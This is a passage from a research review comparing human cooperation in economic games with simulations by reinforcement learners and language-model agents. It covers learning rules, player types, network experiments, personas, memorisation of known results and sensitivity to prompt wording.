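| **Earnings per neighbour after defecting** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
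| **Effect on the chance of cooperating** | Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

After cooperating, the player is more likely to cooperate again if most of its neighbours cooperated too. After defecting, it doesn't respond to their cooperation in this way, because cooperative neighbours make defection more profitable. This looks like moody conditional cooperation, even though the player reacts only to its own earnings.

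Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested whether reinforcement learning could explain people's choices in a group prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. It described them about as well as an explicit rule for moody conditional cooperation did. But the pattern of choices differed from earlier experiments. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate overall, but they did not respond more strongly to others' cooperation.

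If both models fit equally well, choices in repeated games can't show whether people react to each other or to their own earnings. The strategy method gives a clearer answer. Fischbacher and colleagues used it in a one-shot game, where players had no earlier earnings to learn from, and half of them still gave more when others gave more. Aspiration learning may explain how they would behave over many rounds, but they started with this response, whether because they wanted to reciprocate or because they were confused about the payoffs.

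### Q-learners and human cooperation rates

Payoff learners and aspiration learners look only at what an action has just earned. A Q-learner also takes into account where the action leads. It keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future payoff from each action *a* in each situation *s*. After earning *x* and arriving in a new situation *s′*, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\left[x+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

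The learning rate η determines how far the estimate moves, and δ is the weight on future rewards, which corresponds to the continuation probability. A Q-learner can therefore learn to give up 2 points now if its partner's continued cooperation is worth more later.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the last round and occasionally chose at random, and compared them with people in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled for their survey. Across similar conditions, the Q-learners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with people's, though the rates themselves may have differed.

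Schaefer also tried to predict when cooperation begins. Dal Bó and Fréchette's threshold, *p\**, is the chance of meeting a cooperative partner above which cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Schaefer's index also accounts for how strongly the payoffs would pull a population towards cooperation above the threshold and towards defection below it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two pulls are equal at a continuation probability of 0.6. At 0.75, the pull towards cooperation is about 43 times stronger than the pull towards defection.

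According to Schaefer, people start to cooperate when this ratio is close to δ/(1 − δ), which is 1.5 when δ is 0.6 and 3 when δ is 0.75. The index therefore predicts cooperation at 0.75 but little at 0.6. For Q-learners, the critical value also depends on how fast they learn and how often they choose randomly, which has no obvious human equivalent.

### Whether slow learners can represent people

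Many learning algorithms need far more rounds than people have patience for. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) puts the practical limit for human participants at about 100 rounds. The researchers tested eight algorithms against copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Well after round 100, five of the algorithms, including a close relative of Q-learning, still earned between 0.40 and 0.45 per round, no more than the 0.45 expected from random play.

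Q-learners train on the exact payoffs of the game, which people are seeing for the first time, so their long training is an imperfect substitute for the years of social experience people have before entering a laboratory. Slow learning is therefore a strong objection to Q-learning as a description of what people do during an experiment. It matters less for Schaefer's main finding, that the same conditions favour cooperation in Q-learners and people, because that comparison doesn't depend on how quickly either learns. Roth and Erev's learners largely avoid the problem, since they can be compared with people over the same ten rounds.

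Learning quickly may depend on starting with ready-made strategies. S++, one of the eight algorithms, chooses between such strategies and reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also paired it with some of their 58 human participants, over 50 rounds of four games. It earned about as much with people as people earned with each other. Pairs of S++ players earned more than pairs of people, which made S++ less human-like.

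Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, trained algorithms on human data by rewarding them for making the same choice as a person in 8,000 recorded sequences of play, then tested them on 257 others. Human cooperation fell from around 70% to around 40%. Two simple algorithms that ignored the history of the game followed this decline, while Q-learning and related algorithms learned to always defect.

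Lin and colleagues suggest that people may also ignore the history. That seems unlikely, because people reciprocate strongly in other experiments. An algorithm can also match an average curve without predicting how any one person responds to a partner. It is unclear, too, how an algorithm that ignored the history could cooperate less as the test went on, because the researchers had switched off learning by then. Lin and colleagues warn that prediction errors alone can mislead, because two algorithms that chose at random had fairly low errors.

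Q-learning's failure in this test doesn't contradict Schaefer's results, because Schaefer's learners were rewarded for earning points in the game, while those of Lin and colleagues were rewarded for copying people. Constant defection also did badly at copying people, because they cooperated in most of the early rounds.

### Deep reinforcement learners on a map

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single choice. Deep reinforcement learners often play longer games in which they move around a small map and cooperation takes many steps. Researchers call these games sequential social dilemmas. *InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines them as games in which an individual earns more by defecting, but everyone earns less if all defect.

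Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas in 2017. In one of their games, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the map for a while. Agents that maximised only their own rewards rarely fired when apples were plentiful, but fired more often when apples were scarce. A later game, Cleanup, more closely resembles a public goods game. Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Groups of selfish agents neglect the river, and the apples stop growing.

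Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave reinforcement learners a dislike of unequal earnings, adapted from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Since agents collect apples at different times, each agent compared a running average of its recent earnings with those of the others. In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead cleaned the river more. In a second game, where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked, agents that disliked being behind punished those that took too many.

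The new motive also made the games easier to learn. The harm from neglecting the river appears much later, so an agent struggles to connect it to an earlier choice. A dislike of being ahead penalises a free rider immediately. Some of the failures that seem to come from selfishness in these games may therefore come from not learning about delayed consequences, since a far-sighted selfish agent would also want some apples to keep growing.

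These experiments showed that a dislike of inequality can produce cooperation among agents, but they did not compare the agents with people. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. They rewarded agents for having a good reputation and had groups of people play the same game. These agents took turns at cleaning instead of keeping to separate territories, and human groups also tended to take turns when reputation mattered.

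### The climate game

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares reinforcement learners, language models and people in one game. Three companies play ten rounds, and each round represents a decade. Disasters destroy part of every company's capital and become more likely over time. A company can spend money on climate mitigation, which reduces the risk for everyone and may attract investors who care about sustainability.

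The reinforcement learners each maximised their own long-term reward. As a second benchmark, the researchers trained a "social planner", a single agent that controlled all the companies' capital and maximised total profit. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, spent far more on mitigation than either the selfish learners or the planner. They spent less when the prompt included a table of costs and benefits or left out all mention of the climate, but still more than the planner. People also spent a lot, so the paper concludes that language models behave more like people than reinforcement learners do.

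The human evidence comes from three people who played the game once, as one group, so there is only one independent human result. A second group might have spent much less.

The three kinds of player also faced different conditions. The reinforcement learners practised over 80,000 games, while the people and language models worked from a description. The language models' prompt gave them the role of "Chief Sustainability Officer", and a moderator gave people the same information in readable form. The learners received only numbers. The investors also differed, because the companies run by people faced investment patterns copied from an earlier run with language models. Any of these differences could have made people look more like the language models.

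It is also questionable whether spending more than the planner should count as extra cooperation. The planner's policy is meant to maximise the companies' total profit, so spending more lowers that total. People and language models may have wanted to help the climate, or they may have misjudged how much mitigation was worth buying, since even a single company's best policy has no obvious formula. A useful next comparison would be with people who had played many times, because practice would reduce errors but need not change their concern for the climate.

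The language models became much less generous when companies could negotiate. They formed alliances and agreed to spend less, and one company proposed no mitigation. The human participants couldn't communicate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done the same.

### Motives that researchers build in

Researchers can make almost any reinforcement learner cooperate by adding a large enough reward for cooperation. If they give agents a dislike of inequality because people seem to have one, and the agents then share more equally, the result shows that this motive is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it is the motive people have.

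McKee and colleagues' result is more informative because they rewarded agents for a good reputation and not directly for taking turns. The agents' turn-taking was therefore a prediction that the human groups could have contradicted. Still, another motive might have led to the same pattern, just as payoff learners maintain fair offers without any concern for fairness and aspiration learners appear to reciprocate without observing anyone else's moves.

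Researchers can test a motive by measuring it in one game and using it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose all members of a four-person group contribute the same amount to a public good with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. A member who keeps back one token gains 0.6 and moves 1 token ahead of the others. To keep matching them, that member must dislike being ahead enough to give up at least 0.6 tokens to avoid each token of lead. In the dictator game, giving away a point reduces the giver's lead by 2, so anyone who would give up more than 0.5 points to avoid each point of lead should split the sum equally.

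People who match others' contributions because they dislike inequality should therefore also split the money equally as dictators. The average results are compatible with this. About half of players are conditional cooperators, and if half of all dictators gave 50% and the rest gave nothing, the average gift would be 25%, within the usual range of 20% to 30%. But the averages would be the same if the conditional cooperators and the generous dictators were different people.

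## Differences between individuals

The Barcelona experiment can show whether people behave consistently across games, because each visitor played 13 to 18 rounds with changing partners and payoffs. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) described each visitor by their cooperation rates in harmony games, snowdrift games, stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. An algorithm then grouped visitors with similar rates, and it separated them best with five groups.

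### Five types of player

As before, mutual cooperation paid 10 points each and mutual defection 5, while the temptation payoff *T* and the sucker payoff *S* varied.

| Type | Share of visitors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Envious** | 30% | Cooperate only if *S* is at least as large as *T* |
| **Pessimist** | 21% | Cooperate only if *S* is above 5, which gives the best worst case |
| **Optimist** | 20% | Defect only if *T* is above 10, which aims for the highest possible payoff |
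| **Trustful** | 17% | Cooperate almost always |
| **Undefined** | 12% | Cooperate about half the time, with no clear pattern |

Following the envious rule can lose a player points. If *T* is 9 and *S* is 6, cooperating earns 10 points when the other player cooperates and 6 when the other defects, while defecting earns 9 and 5. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the other player does. An envious player still defects, because a cooperator who meets a defector ends up 3 points behind.

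If everyone followed their rule strictly and the undefined players tossed coins, the mixture would produce cooperation rates close to the real ones.

| | Harmony game | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate implied by the five rules** | 87% | 44% | 43% | 23% |
| **Actual rate** | 80% | 40% | 46% | 29% |

This agreement is a weak test, since the rules and the shares come from the same choices. There is stronger evidence that the types exist. When the researchers shuffled choices between people, keeping the total amount of cooperation the same, the clusters disappeared. The five groups also remained when the researchers left out up to 55% of the visitors at random. Each visitor's type is less certain, because each visitor made only about three choices in each kind of game.

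*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* also suggests that such differences are more than random variation. Each participant did ten tasks involving generosity, trust, punishment and other aspects of cooperation. Participants differed widely from each other, but each tended to behave consistently across tasks.

A cooperation rate of 29% in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't mean that a typical person cooperates 29% of the time. This matters when the payoffs change. If an experimenter raises *S* from 3 to 7 and keeps *T* above 10, the game becomes a snowdrift game, and the pessimists start to cooperate while the optimists continue to defect. A model based only on the average rate has no basis for predicting this.

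### Language models on a human network

A researcher who wants to simulate 600 people with a language model can run 600 copies of it. The copies share the same parameters, so none starts out more trusting than another, and each has the same chance of cooperating in the same situation. Their choices can still differ because the program draws each reply partly at random and because their experiences diverge during a repeated game.

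*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Its human benchmark was a large experiment reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). In one part, 625 people each had four neighbours on a square grid whose edges wrapped around. In the other, 604 people each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each round, everyone made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, they earned 7 points each, and if both defected, they earned nothing. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. A player facing a defector therefore earned nothing either way, which makes this a weak form of the dilemma.

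Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put language-model agents in the same positions. In the prompt, they called the two options "green" and "brown", said that the neighbours were human, and asked each agent to maximise its own earnings. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Llama 4 behaved most like people, so the researchers used it for the rest of the work.

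Human cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% and then levelled off, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016). Llama 4's cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, and its rate in a given round typically differed from the human rate by about 10 percentage points. Like people, it cooperated at similar rates on the lattice and the other network. The match on the lattice is partly due to choosing the model that fitted best there, so the other network is the fairer test.

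The differences between individual agents were less like those between people. The table gives the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation of individual rates in brackets. In the reshuffled versions, players had new neighbours every round.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lattice, fixed neighbours** | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| **Varied network, fixed neighbours** | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
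| **Lattice, reshuffled** | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| **Varied network, reshuffled** | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Some spread is only luck. If identical players each cooperate with probability *p* in each of *n* rounds, independently of everything else, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 0.29 and 50 rounds, this standard deviation is 0.064. Llama 4's spread on the lattice is therefore about what identical weighted coins would produce, and the human spread is well over twice as large. Llama 4 agents also repeated their previous choice 58% of the time, close to the 59% expected from such coins, while people repeated theirs 64% of the time.

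On the varied network with fixed neighbours, Llama 4's spread was close to people's, but some of its agents had 2 neighbours there and others had 16. People's spread was about the same on both networks, which suggests that most of it came from differences between the people. Llama 4's spread was more than twice as large on the varied network as on the other, so much of it probably came from the agents' different positions.

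The agents may also have had less chance to develop individual habits. The published prompt for later rounds lists only the choices and earnings from the previous round, whereas people could remember who had let them down earlier. Longer records might make the agents behave more differently from one another, although those differences would still come from experience rather than from the type of agent.

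### A different rule of response

Llama 4 also responded differently to its neighbours. People in this experiment were more likely to cooperate when they and many of their neighbours had just cooperated, the moody pattern described earlier, and the relationship was roughly linear. Llama 4's response was often steeper and was not linear. On the lattice, after Llama 4 had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed by 40 percentage points from that of people with the same share of cooperating neighbours. After defecting, it became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated.

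That last pattern makes sense for an agent trying to earn points, because defecting earns the most among cooperators. Aspiration learners behave the same way. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that people had reacted to their neighbours' actions and not to their earnings, whereas Llama 4 was prompted to maximise its earnings. Without this goal in the prompt, Llama 4 might have behaved more like people.

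### Adding random players

Some people in the original experiment seemed to play without a strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the Llama 4 agents with players who chose at random. On the lattice, changes in cooperation from round to round then matched the human pattern more closely, and the simulated players repeated their previous choice 63% of the time, compared with 64% for humans. The typical error in reproducing how people responded after cooperating fell from 40 points to 26. But the average cooperation rate in each round moved slightly further from the human one, and simulated players who had defected still cooperated less when more of their neighbours cooperated.

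The effect on the spread of individual cooperation rates varied. The next table shows the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution of these rates, in percentage points. The last column is a baseline in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average.

| | Llama 4 only | With 20% random players | Identical weighted coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lattice, fixed neighbours** | 10.1 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
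| **Varied network, fixed neighbours** | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| **Lattice, reshuffled** | 13.6 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| **Varied network, reshuffled** | 10.9 | 9.3 | 12.6 |

The coins came closer to people than the all-Llama population did in three of the four conditions. The coins had an advantage because the researchers gave them the correct average, but a language model should still reproduce differences between people better than identical coins do.

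On the lattice, the coins have the same average as people, so their distance of 8.5 points must come entirely from having the wrong distribution. The similar figures of 8.1 and 8.5 therefore don't support Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' interpretation that independent choices around a common average can largely explain the human spread.

Adding more random players improved the match further, and the distance fell to 3.7 points when half the lattice population chose at random. This is poor evidence that half of people choose at random, and only 12% of the Barcelona visitors looked random. A simpler explanation is that random players cooperate more often than Llama 4 does, so they bring the average closer to the human one and also add a second type of player. Even the match to the human response after cooperating kept improving until 90% of the players were random, where the typical error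 was under 4 points. Such a population hardly responds to its neighbours, so a small error on this measure doesn't show that the agents have learned the human rule.

### Fixed networks and cooperation in 2024

Researchers dispute the human benchmark for networks. In theory, a fixed network can protect cooperators by letting them cluster, if the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost exceeds the number of neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested this with players arranged in a ring in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, cooperation among Yale students stayed high for 50 rounds, but it declined when the experimenters reshuffled the ring every round. A larger online experiment supported the rule across nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours.

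Under a generalised form of the rule, cooperation should also have survived on Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice, where the equivalent ratio was 5.67 and each player had four neighbours. It did not, although Rand and colleagues point out that each network was run only once in the earlier experiment.

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50% of the time and tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from round to round. In the larger experiment, GPT-4 responded somewhat to the ratio and the number of neighbours. Both models are long out of date, so the experiments are mainly useful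 as a test that researchers could repeat with newer models.

### Temperature adds noise

The easiest way to make copies of a model differ more is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next word. If a model gives option *i* a score of *z*, its probability at temperature τ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Raising a model's temperature makes every copy less predictable, but it doesn't make some copies optimists and others pessimists. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so every copy cooperates 75% of the time.

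By the formula for luck, the spread is largest when *p* is 0.5, and over 50 rounds it is then only 0.071. If the copies choose independently with the same probability, no temperature can produce the human spread of 0.170. Real agents react to their neighbours, which could add some variation, but the results barely changed when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave the lattice agents random temperatures between 0 and 2.

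When people play a game only once, a single noisy model could in principle match the distribution of their choices, because researchers can't observe whether each player would choose the same way again. But the model would need the right probability for every option, and changing the temperature only sharpens or flattens the probabilities it already has.

Teo tested this with the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, and one who expects everyone to reason that way should choose 22. People's choices average about 37 and form several clusters, perhaps because some people reason more steps ahead than others. Each Qwen 2.5 model mostly chose one or two numbers, and the largest chose 44.4 with almost no variation at every temperature.

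Teo then pooled models of different sizes and settings. The relative spread of the choices rose from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human 0.200. Pooling can therefore make up most of the missing spread, but a similar spread doesn't mean that the pool contains the same types of reasoner as a human group. Some differences between settings are software artifacts. For example, one model size chose about 0.9 when its numbers were compressed to four bits and about 44.5 at eight bits.

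### Written personas

Another remedy is to give each copy a different persona, a short description of the person it should imitate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told agents that they were high-school students, gave them a gender, or did both, and found little effect. One possible reason is that the five types in the Barcelona data did not differ significantly in age or gender, so knowing a visitor's age and gender would not reveal whether the visitor was envious or trustful.

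Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested three large libraries of personas based on sources such as survey answers and demographic backgrounds. They scored simulations on a scale where 0 is the result of an uninformed guess, such as a random choice, and 100 is the match expected between two groups of people.

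| | Public goods games | Three-person bargaining | Variants of the 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No description** | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| **Best persona library** | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| **Behavioural profile, one feature** | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| **Behavioural profile, all features** | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The best library helped somewhat in each kind of game, but in public goods games the other two libraries did slightly worse than no description.

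### Mixtures fitted to data

Researchers can also estimate how common each type is and build the population to match. Na and colleagues similarly reweighted the persona libraries to fit earlier experiments, then tested them on new versions of the games. The reweighted libraries still did worse than the behavioural profiles. Changing the weights can't produce a free rider if no persona in the library behaves like one.

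Models that mix human types have had some success in predicting behaviour in new settings. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, based on earlier experiments, and found that the shape of the network made no difference to cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' results agreed with this prediction. However, many other models could also have predicted no difference.

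The five Barcelona types make more specific predictions for the 320 games that Cera Palatsi and colleagues reserved for a future experiment. In the earlier example, with *S* at 12 and *T* at 18, the pessimists, the trustful and half of the undefined players should cooperate, 44% in total. That is much more than Llama predicts. The whole set of games could also distinguish the types from the equilibrium, but this game alone could not, because the equilibrium predicts a similar 47%.

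### Behavioural profiles

Na and colleagues proposed profiles that describe what a person did in an earlier experiment. The researchers list features from the literature, 30 of them for public goods games. A language model reads each participant's record and scores each feature from 0 to 10, but only where it can cite evidence. For instance, someone who contributed 20, 20 and 18 tokens, then 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly. A second language model then plays the game many times, each time with a different participant's profile in its prompt. The researchers keep the features that bring the results closer to human ones and test them on new people playing under new rules.

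For public goods games, Na and colleagues built 3,691 profiles from 366 games and tested them on 250 games with 40 new designs, which varied in group size, length, return on contributions and other settings. The most useful single feature in the profiles was withdrawal after others behaved badly. A similar reaction makes human contributions decline, and most of the small models described earlier did not show it in repeated play. Adding the other features did not clearly help, and in bargaining the complete profile did worse than the single feature.

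The score of 65.5, however, compares the efficiency of whole groups, not the behaviour of individuals. Efficiency ranges from 0 if nobody contributed to 1 if everyone contributed everything. A simulation could match the distribution of group results and still have the wrong mixture of individual behaviour within each group.

The result for the 11–20 game has a similar limitation. The score of 73.5 pools games with different payoffs, so a simulation can choose each number about as often as people do overall but choose it in the wrong games. When Na and colleagues compared choices game by game, the model did better without a profile. The profiles brought the overall distribution of choices closer to people's but did not help predict how people respond to a particular change in payoffs, which a researcher testing a new rule would want to know.

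Profiles also transferred unreliably between kinds of game. Those built from public goods games or bargaining improved simulations of the 11–20 game, but profiles from the 11–20 game lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Na and colleagues suggest that a single requested number reveals too little about a person. The best features also differed between language models, so a feature's usefulness may reflect how a model processes its prompt more than a lasting trait of the participant.

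Human consistency across tasks suggests that better transfer should be possible. Testing this would require the same people to play several games. Researchers could build each person's profile from a public goods game and check whether an agent with that profile makes the same offers as that person in the ultimatum game. Na and colleagues' data can't be used for this test because different people played each kind of game.

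## Memorised experiments and sensitivity to wording

Language models learn from text that includes both the textbook solutions to these games and reports of how people played them. Even the Barcelona visitors' choices are free to download. A model that plays like people may therefore be repeating what it has learned about the experiments, without having anything like a preference for fairness or cooperation.

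### The argument from memorisation

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this argument about a naming game like the one in SILICA. Other researchers had reported that groups of language models form shared conventions without central direction, as people do. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the same result would appear if the models recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. For cooperation games, the argument runs as follows:

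1. The training text describes the games and how people played them.
2. A model can recognise a game from its rules, even if the researcher changes the names.
3. A model that recognises a game can produce the moves it has learned to associate with it.
4. Such a model would give human-like results whether or not it had any preference about the outcome.

A human-like result therefore can't, by itself, show that a model has such a preference.

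The training text almost certainly covers these games. To test whether models recognise the naming game, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the instructions and asked whether the text resembled any known theory. Most models correctly identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would prevent models from recognising it.

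The weakest premise is that recognition determines how a model plays. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. Bin Tareaf found some support for this, since whether a model could name the experiment when asked outside the game did not predict how it played. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that when they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most of the answers cited the literature as the basis for the model's choices. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence, but the ultimatum game has a famous human result that a model could easily repeat.

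A model that plays differently from people may still be relying on memory. A model that defects could be recalling the textbook solution, and one that offers half could be recalling how people played in experiments. Since the training text contains both, memory can explain almost any result after the fact. A useful test needs a situation where a model relying on memory would move differently from one following the payoffs.

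### Two replies from the Barcelona comparison

Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their models just repeated known results. First, people had never played the 320 additional games, so there were no results to memorise. Second, Llama, Qwen and Mistral learned from similar internet text but cooperated at very different rates, which suggests that their behaviour depends more on architecture and training than on memorised results.

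A model cannot have memorised the results of the new games, but the match with people was found in the 121 old ones. A model can also apply a memorised rule to new numbers. In the new games, Llama cooperated most where the rule of the envious visitors prescribes it, as it would if it had learned that rule from the published analysis. Twenty-five of the new games are prisoner's dilemmas with a larger temptation payoff, so a memorised answer to the prisoner's dilemma would fit them too.

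The differences between the models are even weaker evidence against memory. Models with similar training text can retain different parts of it, and the same prompt can bring out different parts. If Qwen's training data included more game theory, as Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest it might, then the models would differ in what they had memorised. The researchers also had to remove words that triggered textbook reasoning, so memory had affected play in at least some versions of the prompt.

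### New stories, new numbers and new payoffs

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game. That would be the cleanest test, but researchers would also have to run the game with people because it would have no human benchmark. Changing a familiar game in steps takes less work. Bin Tareaf ran four versions of each game in SILICA, following a proposal by Teo.

| Version | What changes | What it tests |
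|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Nothing | – |
| **New cover story** | The story and the names of the actions | Whether familiar words trigger the behaviour |
| **Shifted numbers** | The surface details and the numbers | Whether the model relies on particular figures |
| **Altered payoffs** | The familiar result no longer pays | Whether the model follows the payoffs or the familiar result |

The altered ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer earns 40 points, is an example of the last version. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the dominant choice. For instance, a researcher could swap the usual payoffs so that cooperating earns 5 points and defecting earns 3 if the other player cooperates, and cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0 if the other player defects. Cooperating then earns more in every round, including the last.

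In Bin Tareaf's altered game, Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. If it had misread the payoffs, it would probably have defected earlier too, and it had no defection to retaliate against. It had most likely learned to associate the last round with defection, since last-round defection is common in textbooks and human experiments. Of the ten models Bin Tareaf could check, three defected in the last round with no incentive to do so.

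Cooperation in the altered game is much less informative, because most of SILICA's models also cooperated nearly all the time in the ordinary game. They would appear to follow the altered payoffs even if they ignored payoffs altogether. A model has clearly responded to the change in payoffs only if it defects in the last round of the ordinary game and cooperates in the last round of the altered one.

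People have not played the altered game, and some might also defect in the last round out of habit. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium outcomes more often than other people did, so knowledge of the literature may influence human play too.

A result can also look memorised when it has a different cause. In SILICA's naming game, six models formed a convention within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's rule could detect one. In the five whose records were complete enough to check, the agents agreed from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first attributed this to the models retrieving a known outcome, but part of the effect came from the order of the list, which was the same for every agent. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the five models needed between 75 and 129 meetings to form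 a convention.

### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf also tested how much SILICA's results depended on the prompt by changing one feature of it at a time. Some changes affected only the form, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order or describing the agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence. Others affected the content or the set-up, such as giving the agent a self-interested persona, using moral language or asking it to reason step by step.

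Each contrast compares how one model behaves in one game under a changed prompt and under the standard one. Changes of form had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 contrasts (11%), and changes of content did in 56 of 111 (50%). Some individual effects were very large.

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | Actions in the opposite order | Cooperation fell from 85% to about 27% |
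| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Actions in the opposite order | Cooperation fell from 94% to about 54% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | Persona in a table | Contributions to the public good rose by 21 percentage points |
| **Qwen3-8B** | Step-by-step reasoning | Cooperation fell from 100% to about 1% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | Self-interested persona | Cooperation fell from 100% to 0% |

The shares of 11% and 50% are only rough measures of sensitivity. Bin Tareaf excluded contrasts in which every run had the same result under both prompts. These contrasts are evidence of stability, so the true shares may be lower. On the other hand, each changed prompt had only ten runs, too few to detect small effects. The content category also combines changes that a model should respond to, such as an instruction to be self-interested, with changes that add no information about the game, such as an instruction to reason first.

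Larger models can be just as sensitive to how a prompt is formatted. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. This persona was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table, with the same meaning each time. When two copies of a model played each other, cooperation rates differed between formats by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

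GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperated. It earned 2 points more per round when the persona was in a table than when it was in prose. That is the largest difference possible with the usual payoffs, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. With the bulleted list, it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it cooperated about 73% of the time.

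Yet when two copies with bulleted personas played each other, they cooperated 76 points less than two copies with prose personas. Retaliation could explain why the list had a much larger effect here. A program that always cooperates never responds to a defection, but a copy of GPT-5.2 can, and a few early defections may then end cooperation for the rest of the game. The follow-up study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), found that interaction can either amplify or reduce the effect of wording, depending on the model and the change. Testing a prompt on a single agent is therefore not enough to show that a simulated group will be stable.

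Other changes had smaller effects. Ye and colleagues found that showing the earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. Calling the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" generally increased cooperation.

### Llama and Qwen in two studies

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B played most like people and that Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the Nash equilibrium. In SILICA's prisoner's dilemma, however, Llama cooperated in 94% of rounds, which does not look human, and Qwen cooperated in every round, although the equilibrium is to defect.

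The two studies differ in at least six ways that could affect cooperation.

| | Cera Palatsi and colleagues | SILICA |
|---|---|---|
| **Games** | 121 payoff combinations, 25 of them prisoner's dilemmas | One prisoner's dilemma |
| **Length** | One round | Ten rounds, with a record of recent ones |
| **Other player** | An anonymous player, with no feedback | A copy of the same model |
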